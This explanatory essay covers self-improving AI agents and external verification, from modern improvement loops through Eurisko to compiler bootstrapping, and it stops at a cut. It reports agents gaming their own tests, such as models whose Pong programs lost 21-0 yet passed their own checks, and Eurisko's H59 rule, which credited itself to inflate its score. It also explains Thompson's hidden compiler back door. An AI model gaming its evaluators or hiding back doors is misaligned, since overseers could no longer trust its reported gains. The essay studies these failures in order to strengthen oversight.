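# Self-improving AI agents: what limits them and why their improvements need outside checks

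## What is a self-improving AI agent, and what does it need?

A self-improving AI agent is a program that changes its own code, instructions or training and keeps the changes that seem to help. Many are coding agents, which read a software project, edit its files and run its tests. Their own source is also a software project, so they can edit and test it in the same way. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", but most of the practical work is very new. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 onwards, and 74% of them date from 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

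### Model, scaffold and agent

The core of such an agent is a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. On its own, a model turns one text into another and stops. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model: its instructions, the memory it can consult, the tools it can call, and the logic that determines when to call the model again and when to finish. Together, the model and scaffold make an agent, a system that can act over many steps.

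Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The passing state of the current task, such as the conversation so far or a half-made plan, is separate from both, and the agent discards it when the task ends. Self-modification means a change to θ or Σ that persists in later work. An agent that discovers halfway through a task that a folder is empty has changed only its passing state, so it has not modified itself.

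Changing an agent's weights requires a training run and can affect any part of its behaviour. Changing the scaffold usually means editing text files, which a person can read and revert.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs, and its logs show that it wastes many steps opening files one by one to find where a function is defined. It writes itself a search tool and adds a line to its prompt about when to use the tool. These changes leave its weights untouched. We will call the new version A′.

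To find out whether A′ is better, a test program runs both versions on the same 50 bugs, with the same limits on time and money. The old version fixes 27 and A′ fixes 31. A′ fixes seven bugs that the old version didn't, but fails on three that the old version fixed. The system keeps a new version if it fixes more bugs than the old one, so A′ becomes the current agent and the next round starts from it. If A′ had fixed only 26, the system would have restored the old files and recorded the attempt as a failure.

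This cycle of proposing, testing and keeping or rejecting is an improvement loop. The 50 bugs and the program that scores the repairs are the evaluator. The rule that turns the score into a decision is the gate:

next A = A′ if the gate accepts A′, and A otherwise

The gate saw 50 bugs, while the agent will go on to meet thousands. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, define the quantity that matters as an average over the tasks q on which the agent will reuse the change, with both versions on the same budget B:

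expected gain = average over q of [score(A′, q; B) − score(A, q; B)]

The difference between 31 and 27 is only an estimate of this. The three lost bugs may be bad luck, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, or they may belong to a kind of bug on which the search tool misleads the agent. If A′ is actually no better on the wider range of work, the loop has made a false promotion. Researchers try to catch false promotions with a held-out test, a set of tasks kept out of the search for improvements and saved for a final measurement.

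### What changes, and who checks it

The search tool was a change to the scaffold. The same agent could also improve other things, and calling all of these changes "self-improvement" hides large differences between them.

| What improves | In the coding agent | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | It rereads its repair and corrects a mistake | Until the task ends |
| The scaffold | It adds a search tool | Until a later edit removes it |
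| The weights | It trains on its own successful repairs | In every later use of the model |
| The evaluator | It writes new test bugs | In every later decision to keep or reject |
| The research process | It designs the experiments behind its successor | In the systems that follow |

The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu groups the first two rows with temporary updates to the weights in one category, improvement during deployment, which contains 393 papers. Another 340 papers cover lasting changes to the weights, 318 cover the evaluator, 139 cover the automation of research, and the remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety. These proportions are rough, because a single annotator checked the sorting and about one in seven of the papers added in a second search turned out to be peripheral.

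The survey also classifies systems by the role of people. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and control what is deployed. In a closed loop, the system proposes, approves and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers have a human on the loop. They also study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which the evaluator is fixed and external, rather than open-ended systems that also rewrite the criteria for success. Similarly, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) finds that 69% of 45 systems improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key.

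Published papers may not be a good guide to the most advanced work, because it happens inside companies that choose what to disclose. One of them, Anthropic, says in its essay *When AI builds itself* that the fully closed loop is still in the future. People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter and which results to trust.

### Why a better answer is not recursive self-improvement

Suppose an agent writes a bug fix, runs the tests, sees one fail and corrects its code. The fix is better, but the agent hasn't changed, and it may make the same mistake on a similar bug tomorrow. *MetaRSI / RSI2* says that revising an answer "leaves nothing behind". This is true even when the answers are impressive. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, searches through candidate programs and improves them, but Zhou and colleagues class that search as task solving because only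 the output gets better.

By one definition, a coding agent evolves only if a change to it meets four conditions. The change must alter an identifiable part of the agent and come from the agent's own coding experience. The agent must then use the change in later work and perform better than its earlier version under comparable conditions. Storing experience is not enough. CTIM-Rover, for example, added a memory of past repairs to an existing repair agent but did not outperform the agent without it. Its developers suspected that irrelevant memories were interfering.

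Recursive self-improvement also requires each improved version to be better at producing the next one. The search tool would meet this requirement if it helped the agent find its way around its own source code, so that the next useful change came sooner, but not if it helped only with other people's bugs. We can't tell which is true from a score on 50 bugs. We could test it by giving the old and new versions the same agent to work on and the same budget, then comparing the improvements each produced.

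Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, use the term less strictly, requiring only that a system keep its changes and use the updated version to make more of them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the stricter sense to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who required that a system get better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, also requires the system to make its own tests harder without gaining the power to corrupt them. Good's argument depends on Yudkowsky's sense, since a system that keeps adding changes at a constant rate would not produce an intelligence explosion.

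Two research environments from late 2026 show how broad the looser sense is. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a strong model improves a separate, weaker system. Some of the gains are big, but the experiments do not show whether the improved systems would do better research themselves. In *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), each accepted version takes over the next round of improvement. One run began with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a broad instruction to improve its knowledge. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 82% to 85% and then to 88%. The second version inherited the first version's work, but the two equal gains are not evidence that it was a better improver, because an improver that never changed could have produced the same scores.

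Self-improvement is difficult partly because doing a task and improving an agent can be different skills. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, relies on the two being similar, since both are programming. *Hyperagents* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to be similar outside coding, and lets the agent also modify the part of itself that proposes improvements.

### Three things that may be missing

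When an improvement loop works poorly, the fault may lie in its infrastructure, its method or its evaluator. The infrastructure is what the loop runs on: computing power, isolated environments where a bad change can do no damage, test data, logs, version history and a way to undo changes. The method is how the system proposes changes, searches among them and learns from the results. The evaluator scores the proposed changes.

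RSIGym is an unusually concrete example of this infrastructure. Its research agent works in a small container without a graphics processor and uses separate services to train models, run them, generate data, score candidates and execute code. The system checks every call against the agent's permissions and remaining budget, and the services keep their own records. The total budget was $500 per benchmark in the main experiments. An earlier benchmark, PostTrainBench, gives agents a powerful processor and internet access but no starter code, so a poor result may come from faulty supporting code as easily as from bad ideas. Self-improving agents also need infrastructure for undoing and comparing changes. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes recording every event in a run, so that a system can split the run at the point of a change, continue both branches and compare them. The paper argues that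 this design would help but doesn't test it on a self-improving agent.

Researchers disagree about which of the three is the bottleneck. *MEGA* (2026) describes an "infrastructure bottleneck" in agent development. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that the problem is the method, because people design a fixed learning loop and the agent cannot adapt how it learns. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that an agent can get only as good as the test that scores it.

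These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each puts the boundary between infrastructure and method in a different place. The "infrastructure" that *MEGA* calls for includes reasoning over past experience to guide the next change, which is method by the definitions above. The classification of evaluation varies even more. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as infrastructure for the loop, while Liu and van der Schaar count an agent's evaluation of its own learning among the abilities it must acquire. Both views have merit. Evaluation needs infrastructure to run 50 tests safely, repeatedly and under identical conditions, but it also needs a method for choosing those tests, which more computing power can't provide.

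The "knowledge" run in RSI-Env shows that the infrastructure for self-improvement can work without clearly improving the agent. The infrastructure trained the model, stored the versions and measured the results. The agent's score on SimpleQA rose by six points, but its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. Both tests measure knowledge of a sort, so whether the run improved the agent's knowledge depends on which test is used. The environment's gate checked neither score, since it accepted any update that was valid and ran.

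### Degrees of external verification

An agent that can edit files can also edit test files, so it can raise its score by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. This is gaming the test, which means raising the score without doing better at what it was meant to measure. An agent can do this without intending to cheat. Guo and colleagues had language models write programs to play Atari games, along with the tests for those programs. In Pong, six of seven models finished with a program that lost 21–0, the worst possible result, yet those programs scored between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1 on the models' own tests.

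External verification is checking by an evaluator whose criteria, data and code the improving system cannot change. The least demanding form keeps the evaluator's code out of the agent's reach, as RSI-Env does with a separate controller that holds the evaluation criteria and the version records. An agent that knows the test tasks can still tune itself to them, so a stricter form also hides the data. Guo and colleagues add an audit that the agent can neither write nor see. The audit runs the current program and the candidate on hidden games and rejects the candidate if it does clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the candidate was accepted, because a numerical score would give it a new target to optimize for.

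When a task has no answer that a program can check, the evaluator is often another model. A model that grades its own work tends to repeat its mistakes when grading, and Chen and colleagues describe training loops that give the highest rewards to the errors the model is most confident about. An evaluator that the system did not train and cannot retrain is less likely to share the system's mistakes, though it may still share some if both models were trained on much the same text.

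All of these arrangements can exist inside one company, which picks the tests, reads the results and profits from good ones. The remaining degree of independence is checking by people outside the organisation. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic says that organisations, and eventually probably societies, need tools to verify what AI systems are doing. But Chen and colleagues say the least studied area in the field is how to measure self-improvement in ways fit for use in governance. Outside checks are also not always stronger, because an outside auditor who relies on published test tasks may be easier to fool than an in-house team with secret ones.

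How much of this checking a self-improving system needs is partly a historical question. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, rewrote its own rules under his supervision, and compilers, program-repair tools and automated machine learning have been producing or changing programs for decades. We can ask who decided that their changes were good, and on what evidence. For current agents, we can also ask how much they gain from rewriting themselves, how many test tasks it takes to trust a gain, and whether a mathematical proof could replace the tests. Good raised the broader question of whether improvements compound or are limited by the cost of computing and experiments. A more immediate question is whether AI research by AI is short of infrastructure, methods or judgement.

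## What happened when Eurisko rewrote its own rules?

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, a program Lenat built at Stanford for his doctoral thesis. AM invented mathematical concepts but could not change the rules it used to invent them. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing.

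AM started with about 100 concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets, and about 250 heuristics that Lenat had written by hand. Some heuristics proposed small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and put them on an agenda, a list ordered by priority. Others rated the concepts. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) explains that a concept's rating could depend on how many examples it had, or on its links to concepts already rated highly, and that AM used these ratings to choose what to explore next. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers. It also found theorems such as unique factorisation (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way).

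Some of the heuristics behind these discoveries were very simple. Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who later rebuilt parts of AM and Eurisko, describes one in *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987). If some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, the rule defines the overlap as a new concept. Haase explains that AM used this rule to single out the factorisations that were pairs of numbers, which led it to the primes. Another heuristic restricted addition to primes. AM found that the sums covered the even numbers, which led it to Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem from the eighteenth century.

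### Why the method worked for mathematics

AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language in which programs are lists that other programs can take apart and rebuild. The definition of "a set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" and get "a list of lists", which is also a sensible mathematical idea. AM could not predict this. It changed the code, treated the new code as the definition of some concept, and searched for examples.

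*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a 1984 paper by Lenat and Brown, argued that AM owed much of its success to the form in which it stored its concepts. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so many useful mathematical functions are very short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often produces another. Lenat had already drawn this conclusion in 1983 in *EURISKO*, his main paper on that program, where he wrote that it made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". The advantage faded as AM ran, because its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to these longer programs seldom produced anything useful.

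Lenat at first blamed AM's difficulties on a shortage of heuristics. AM had reached new fields such as number theory but had no new rules for exploring them. So in 1976 he began applying AM's heuristics to each other. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these parts were blocks of Lisp more than a page long. The kinds of changes that had turned one mathematical function into another almost always made a good heuristic useless, and sometimes harmful.

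This explanation came from the program's builder, and other researchers could not easily check it. In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider problem: AI researchers built impressive programs without stating clearly how they worked. They warned at the start of the paper (reprinted in Partridge 1990) that a program's performance makes people believe the written theory, even though the theory may not match the program in detail. They suspected that AM's control structure was more complicated than Lenat's account of it, in which the program simply took the highest-priority task. Lenat had credited AM's discoveries to its heuristics. If code he had not described also contributed, anyone who copied only the heuristics would miss part of what produced the discoveries.

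Lenat and Brown replied that many of the complaints were misreadings, or came from condensing large pieces of code into brief English phrases. They maintained that the control structure was as simple as Lenat had said, but that he had described the rules too thinly. They admitted that the thesis contained some real inconsistencies and that Lenat should have supplied the code. More damagingly, they conceded that the code behind simple-looking terms such as "not often" and "similar to" contained a lot of knowledge about mathematics, which a reader of the published heuristics would not have known was there. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly concludes that AM's apparent inventiveness was partly a property of its encoding.

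### How Eurisko stored and changed its rules

In Eurisko, Lenat tried to give heuristics the advantage that mathematical concepts had in AM. The program stored everything it worked on in units, which were records made up of named slots. A unit for a type of gun had slots for its general class, the damage it did, and the person or heuristic that had created the unit. Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could examine and change another just as it could a gun or a set. Lenat split the old IF and THEN parts into dozens of specialised slots, such as one for a quick test of relevance and another for what to print at the end. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes to the code began to make sense again.

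Eurisko's record of a thing was called a unit, and it included a score from 0 to 1000, called Worth, for the thing's value. Lenat scored the value of the record separately. Eurisko lowered one gun's Worth from 500 to 100 after many simulated battles in which heavily armoured ships were invulnerable to it. The score for the gun's record fell only from 500 to 400, after Eurisko had spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and found little.

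Each broad topic, such as games or number theory, had its own agenda of tasks. Eurisko selected a topic, then a task from its agenda, then heuristics that might help. After each task, it recorded how long the task took and which rules had succeeded. Lenat also represented this control loop as units, which helped the program explain what it was doing and detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop. His original purpose was to let Eurisko rewrite the loop, but he admitted that this "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

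Changes to individual heuristics went better. One rule, H12, had succeeded many times, so another heuristic led Eurisko to generalise it by replacing an AND in its test of relevance with an OR. The altered rule passed this first test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited any change to the main connective in a slot. Most of these rules were likely to be too broad, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The narrow rule about AND and OR survived, along with a variant of one of the others.

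This is an improvement loop in the modern sense, and one of its failures helped improve later proposals. Eurisko had less success with ordinary program code. It learned that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are identical, could sometimes replace the slower test EQUAL, and it made that substitution in its own code. Most of the substitutions introduced bugs, though a few were improvements. Eurisko succeeded at programming only with functions that Lenat had divided into units, where each slot held a small piece of code of a predictable kind.

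### H59 and the protected layer

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat examined it and at first could not understand why it rated so highly. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, even though other rules had done the work.

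Deleting H59 would not have fixed the weakness, since Eurisko could create another rule that did the same thing. Lenat found the general problem particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally protected a small layer of code so that the rest of the system could not modify it.

This was an early but limited form of external verification. Lenat described the remedy in one sentence, which does not say what the protected code contained or how well it worked. Protected code can stop a rule from editing the list of discoverers, but it can't make Worth a good measure of usefulness. A rule might still earn a high score by producing conjectures that the ratings overvalued, much as today's coding agents can game a test without changing its code. Eurisko was especially vulnerable because, as *Beyond Fixed Representations*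 points out, its heuristics also revised the heuristics that judged what was worth pursuing.

Lenat described another bug as even stranger. During what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The new rule was also machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, which ended the problem. If Eurisko had reached that rule last, it would have deleted every heuristic it had created. Lenat attributed the outcome to luck, and no check had stopped the rule from taking effect.

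### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous through the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game. Each entrant designed a fleet of up to 100 spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than 100 pages of rules on armour, weapons, fuel and damage. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly 10 possible values each, so there were some 10^50 possible designs for a single ship. The battles needed little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually won.

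Lenat manually added 146 units describing the game and gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program changed the design, ran a simulated battle lasting 2 to 30 minutes, and looked for differences between the winner and the loser. It then proposed several rules, any of which could explain the result, and checked them against past battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and ran battles between them. This was more careful than just keeping the winner, because it helped to identify which difference had mattered.

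The method still made mistakes about causes. Energy guns were failing because ships could carry enough armour to stop them, but Eurisko derived the rule that a weapon with no effect at one range was probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this a good rule anyway. Luck also helped in one simulation, where a tiny lifeboat was the only survivor of its fleet and the enemy could not hit it, round after round. Eurisko put a similar ship into its later fleets and then searched for a ship that could destroy it.

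Lenat's fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Most rivals brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. After four exchanges, the count was 46 to 1. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Lenat later told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played Traveller by hand.

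The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to close the loopholes Eurisko had found, which made many of its best designs illegal or useless. Its general heuristics were still valid, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs, and Eurisko won again with a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. A rule Eurisko had made itself helped with later work, which is what recursive self-improvement would need. But Lenat did not compare this search with one that started without the 1981 heuristics, so we can't tell how much time they saved.

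Eurisko won with Lenat's help. It ran for about 1,300 hours on Xerox Lisp machines, mostly overnight, and Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, or about 100 times in all. He removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important, while he identified the rest and caught errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time.

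Lenat also acknowledged that the program had found loopholes in the rules of the game, and that little of what it discovered applied to real naval design. For example, the rules said that a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit harmlessly left 100. This was fair, since the aim was to win the tournament. If the aim had been to design better warships, accepting these designs as improvements would have been a false promotion.

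The tournament was also a test that neither Lenat nor Eurisko could alter, and its results confirmed that the simulated victories carried over to play against people. The results were weaker evidence that the program had found something beyond human players, because the runner-up in 1981 had a similar fleet, though a less extreme one without the tiny unhittable ship.

### Mathematics without a tournament

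Eurisko also worked on mathematics, the design of three-dimensional computer chips and several other subjects. The results Lenat reported for the three largest efforts came from quite different kinds of evaluation.

| Subject | Machine time | How the results were judged | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller fleets | About 1,300 hours | Simulated battles, then a tournament | Two tournament wins |
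| Mathematics | About 500 hours | Eurisko's own ratings, then human inspection | 200 interesting concepts out of about 1,000 |
| Chip design | More than 10,000 hours | Analysis of each device's behaviour, with advice from a Stanford expert | One interesting device in about 500 plausible candidates |

The 200 interesting mathematical results included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot. One heuristic was to search for a fast way to compute an inverse function if the program was going to use it even once. Eurisko derived this from its experience that multiplying numbers was quick but finding all the ways to factor a number was slow. The heuristic is sound, but it is about computing in general, and Lenat wrote that "sadly" the program had devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

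Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored those fields too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. The difficulty of evaluating concepts may also have held Eurisko back. A simulated battle has a winner, but whether a concept is interesting depends partly on who is judging. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, observes that it is easy to generate endless true theorems but much harder to say which ones mathematicians will care about. The answer may depend as much on the social history of mathematics as on abstract principles. Eurisko rated its own concepts and Lenat's side then inspected them, but neither judgement could be checked against an independent result.

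### Representation, knowledge or evaluation?

In 1983, Lenat explained these results by how the heuristics were represented. Mutating heuristics written as large blocks of Lisp had produced rubbish, but mutations were often useful once the heuristics were divided among many small slots. Eurisko still needed new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found. This is good evidence that representation was a limit, but not that it was the only one, because Lenat was improving other parts of the program over the same six years. He also called his argument about which subjects suited Eurisko "admittedly circular", since he had drawn the criteria from the successes and failures they were supposed to explain.

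Haase made the problem of representation more precise. A fixed stock of concepts yields only a limited number of combinations. For example, a rule that combines two concepts at a time can try about 100² = 10,000 ordered pairs of 100 concepts before it runs out. To go further, a program must use its new concepts as material for the next round, a requirement Haase called closure. The number of possible concepts then grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

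AM's move from sets to numbers, perhaps its best moment, did not meet that criterion. AM had loosened its test for whether two lists were equal into a test for whether they had the same size. It then used a heuristic called CANONIZE to look for a standard form in which any two lists of the same size would be equal. This form replaced every element with the symbol T, so any list of three things became (T T T). Lenat named these lists "Numbers", and AM went on to define addition and multiplication for them.

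But CANONIZE could recognise only groupings that came from simple changes to a list, such as adding, deleting or reordering its elements. It could find no further grouping in a row of identical Ts, so the heuristic worked only once. Haase also argued that the idea of a number as something shared by all lists of one size was in Lenat's label and not in the program. In Haase's own program, Cyrano, the number five was the class of all lists with five elements, and later rules could analyse that class. He hoped Cyrano would go on to find fractions and other kinds of number, but as of 1987 it had not.

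Closure can keep a process going without making it useful. H59 was a machine-made rule that fed back into Eurisko's work very successfully, and its high Worth would have given it preference over better rules. A system that builds on its own results therefore needs a way to recognise the bad ones. For much of Eurisko's life, Lenat did this. Ren and colleagues cite a similar criticism from 1987 by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued that systems like Eurisko depended heavily on the user to interpret their output and prune bad heuristics, and had no autonomous way of assigning credit.

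By then Lenat had come to think that Eurisko lacked the general knowledge that lets people learn new things from what they already know. For each new subject, he had needed to enter many concepts and heuristics by hand. Lenat (1995) wrote that learning happens "at the fringe of what one already knows", and that the only solution was to "prime the pump" with a million hand-written statements. He started this project, Cyc, in 1984. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it eventually grew to about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

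Cyc's disappointing record counts against the idea that Eurisko lacked only knowledge. It isn't a direct test, because Cyc became a separate project rather than an old discovery program with more facts. Of the three explanations, representation has the clearest before-and-after evidence. The need for better evaluation is clearest in Lenat's daily routine, since he could let Eurisko generate and test designs overnight but couldn't leave it alone for weeks to decide which of its own rules to keep.

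### How much one program can prove

The single case of H59 is enough to show that a self-modifying program can come to exploit its own scoring system without anyone designing it to do so, and that a safeguard the program can modify is weak protection. Lenat had little reason to invent an embarrassing bug, and his explanation of how it worked is specific enough to be convincing.

To show that Eurisko gained from rewriting its heuristics, Lenat would have had to run it with and without that ability, on the same problems and for the same time. He came closest in a simulation of biological evolution, where he reported that the organisms progressed "almost not at all" under random mutation and quite rapidly under heuristics that the program had found. His main paper gives no figures for the difference. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because it produced novel behaviour,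 but a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase was kinder, noting that Lenat had at least returned to AM's problems, whereas most AI researchers abandoned a program after a few good examples.

The tournament victories are better supported than the rest of the story because they happened in public. A hobby magazine printed the 1981 fleet, although its list includes several small ships where Lenat's paper describes only one. Other parts are less certain. Lenat wrote in 1982 that he looked forward to the next year's tournament, but a LessWrong article by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox says that he agreed to stay away after the organisers threatened to cancel the tournament if he entered again.

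For four decades, other researchers could not inspect Eurisko's code. Lenat kept it private and later said he had no copy. He died in August 2023. That November, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that both programs were in an archive of old Stanford files, found by searching for file names printed in Lenat's thesis. A password had protected the files until Lenat's death. The code is dense and often uncommented, but it may be complete. Another programmer, seveno4, got Eurisko running on a revived version of its original Lisp system with almost no changes.

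The discovery shows that there was a working program behind the papers, but not yet how well Eurisko improved itself. The Traveller runs were done on Xerox machines, and the final state of that work is probably lost, so the recovered version may not be the one that designed the winning fleets. A rerun would also lack Lenat's morning reviews, which could make it more informative than the original. Each unit has a slot recording whether a person or another heuristic created it, so researchers could let the program run undisturbed and count how many of the rules it creates survive, and how many of those are any good.

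## How have compilers, evolved programs and automatic repair been checked?

Compilers, automatic repair tools and evolved programs give better evidence about checking than Eurisko's protected layer does, because other people could rerun the systems or inspect their output. All of them generate or change code, but people have checked the results in very different ways.

### Compilers that compile themselves

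A compiler translates the source code that people write into an executable, the machine code that a computer runs. Many compilers are written in the language they compile. A new version of a C compiler, for example, may be written in C, so it needs an existing C compiler to turn it into an executable. Programmers call this bootstrapping.

GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, builds itself three times by default. Write c(s, b) for the executable that compiler b produces from source code s. If s is the source code of the new GCC, the three stages are:

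stage 1 = c(s, existing compiler)

stage 2 = c(s, stage 1)

stage 3 = c(s, stage 2)

Stages 1 and 2 usually contain different machine code, because different compilers produced them. But they are translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output when they compile s. Those outputs are stages 2 and 3, which should therefore be identical. *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's internal manual, explains that a working compiler should produce the same files whichever compiler built it. GCC's installation instructions add that a mismatch normally means stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly.

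Bootstrapping is also a modest kind of self-improvement. Suppose the new version produces faster programs. Stage 1 does not run faster itself, because the old compiler produced its machine code, but it compiles stage 2, which does run faster. Stage 3 is identical to stage 2, so the gain stops there until someone changes the source. GCC can also record which parts of its code run most often and use the record to rebuild itself, which made version 3.3 about 7% faster at compiling C programs.

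Comparing the stages catches many accidental errors, but the only test case is the compiler itself. Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the comparison tests only the features that the compiler's own source uses. A compiler whose source never divides two numbers could mistranslate every division in other programs and still pass.

### Thompson's back door

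Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a more serious weakness in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He began with a harmless example. In C, the symbol \v stands for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add this symbol to the compiler, a programmer first writes the number 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it. The new executable can translate \v, so the programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but each executable inserts it into the next one it compiles.

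Thompson used the same method to hide a back door. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password he knew. He then added code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the new executable. After compiling this version once, he could delete both additions from the source. The source would then show nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the infected compiler would produce another infected compiler. Such a compiler can pass the three-stage comparison, because stages 2 and 3 contain the same back door.

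Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Thompson's compiler. Wheeler writes that Thompson planted it on another group at Bell Labs, where nobody detected it. In the online notes *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi relays a story that someone saw the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that story is true, the three-stage comparison would have caught this compiler, but only because of a bug that Thompson could have fixed.

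### Checking with a second compiler

Thompson was too pessimistic in concluding that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves. In 1998, the programmer Henry Spencer briefly suggested a check using a second, unrelated compiler. Wheeler worked out the details, proved when the check succeeds, and named it diverse double-compiling.

The simplest case is a suspect compiler that, according to its supplier, came from compiling its own source code s with an earlier build of the same source. The check has three steps:

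1. Compile s with the trusted compiler, giving an executable X.
2. Compile s again with X, giving an executable Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

X will look nothing like the suspect compiler, because an unrelated compiler produced it. But if the suspect is clean, both are translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and Y should match the suspect exactly. If the suspect contains a back door that is missing from s, Y will not contain it and the two will not match.

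Wheeler proved that if the two executables match, and certain assumptions hold, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. He also proved that a clean compiler will always match under suitable conditions. A mismatch therefore means that at least one of those conditions has failed, though finding out which may take a lot of work. Neither proof shows that the source is harmless or free of bugs. Someone still has to review the source, but that is much easier than reviewing machine code.

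The check mainly assumes that nothing in the trusted compiler or the computers involved would corrupt the result. The trusted compiler must also interpret the source as intended, and the compiler that the source describes must always give the same output for the same input. The trusted compiler can be slow, lack features or have bugs that don't affect the result. To escape detection, an attacker would need to corrupt both the trusted compiler and the suspect one, and defenders can repeat the check with other compilers, including secret ones.

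An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson casts some doubt on this kind of independence, because programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replied that their experiment covered a million test inputs, while double-compiling depends on how two compilers handle one particular program's source code. Two unrelated compilers might share an ordinary bug, but they are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying back door by accident.

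Wheeler tried the method on a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The corrupted compiler passed the bootstrap test, but double-compiling detected the corruption, and the differences between the two executables showed that the compiler treated a login program specially. With tcc, a small C compiler, the check failed at first for reasons unrelated to tampering. One was that tcc stored 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and left old memory contents in the other two.

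The largest test used Intel's compiler to check GCC. The first attempt failed because GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, reused part of stage 1 in stage 2 without recompiling it. After Wheeler corrected this, the executables matched exactly, which showed that the method works on a big industrial compiler. However, he had built the GCC executable himself, because his Linux supplier had not recorded enough information for him to recreate the one it distributed, so the test did not check the copy that people were using.

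### GenProg and the missing repairs

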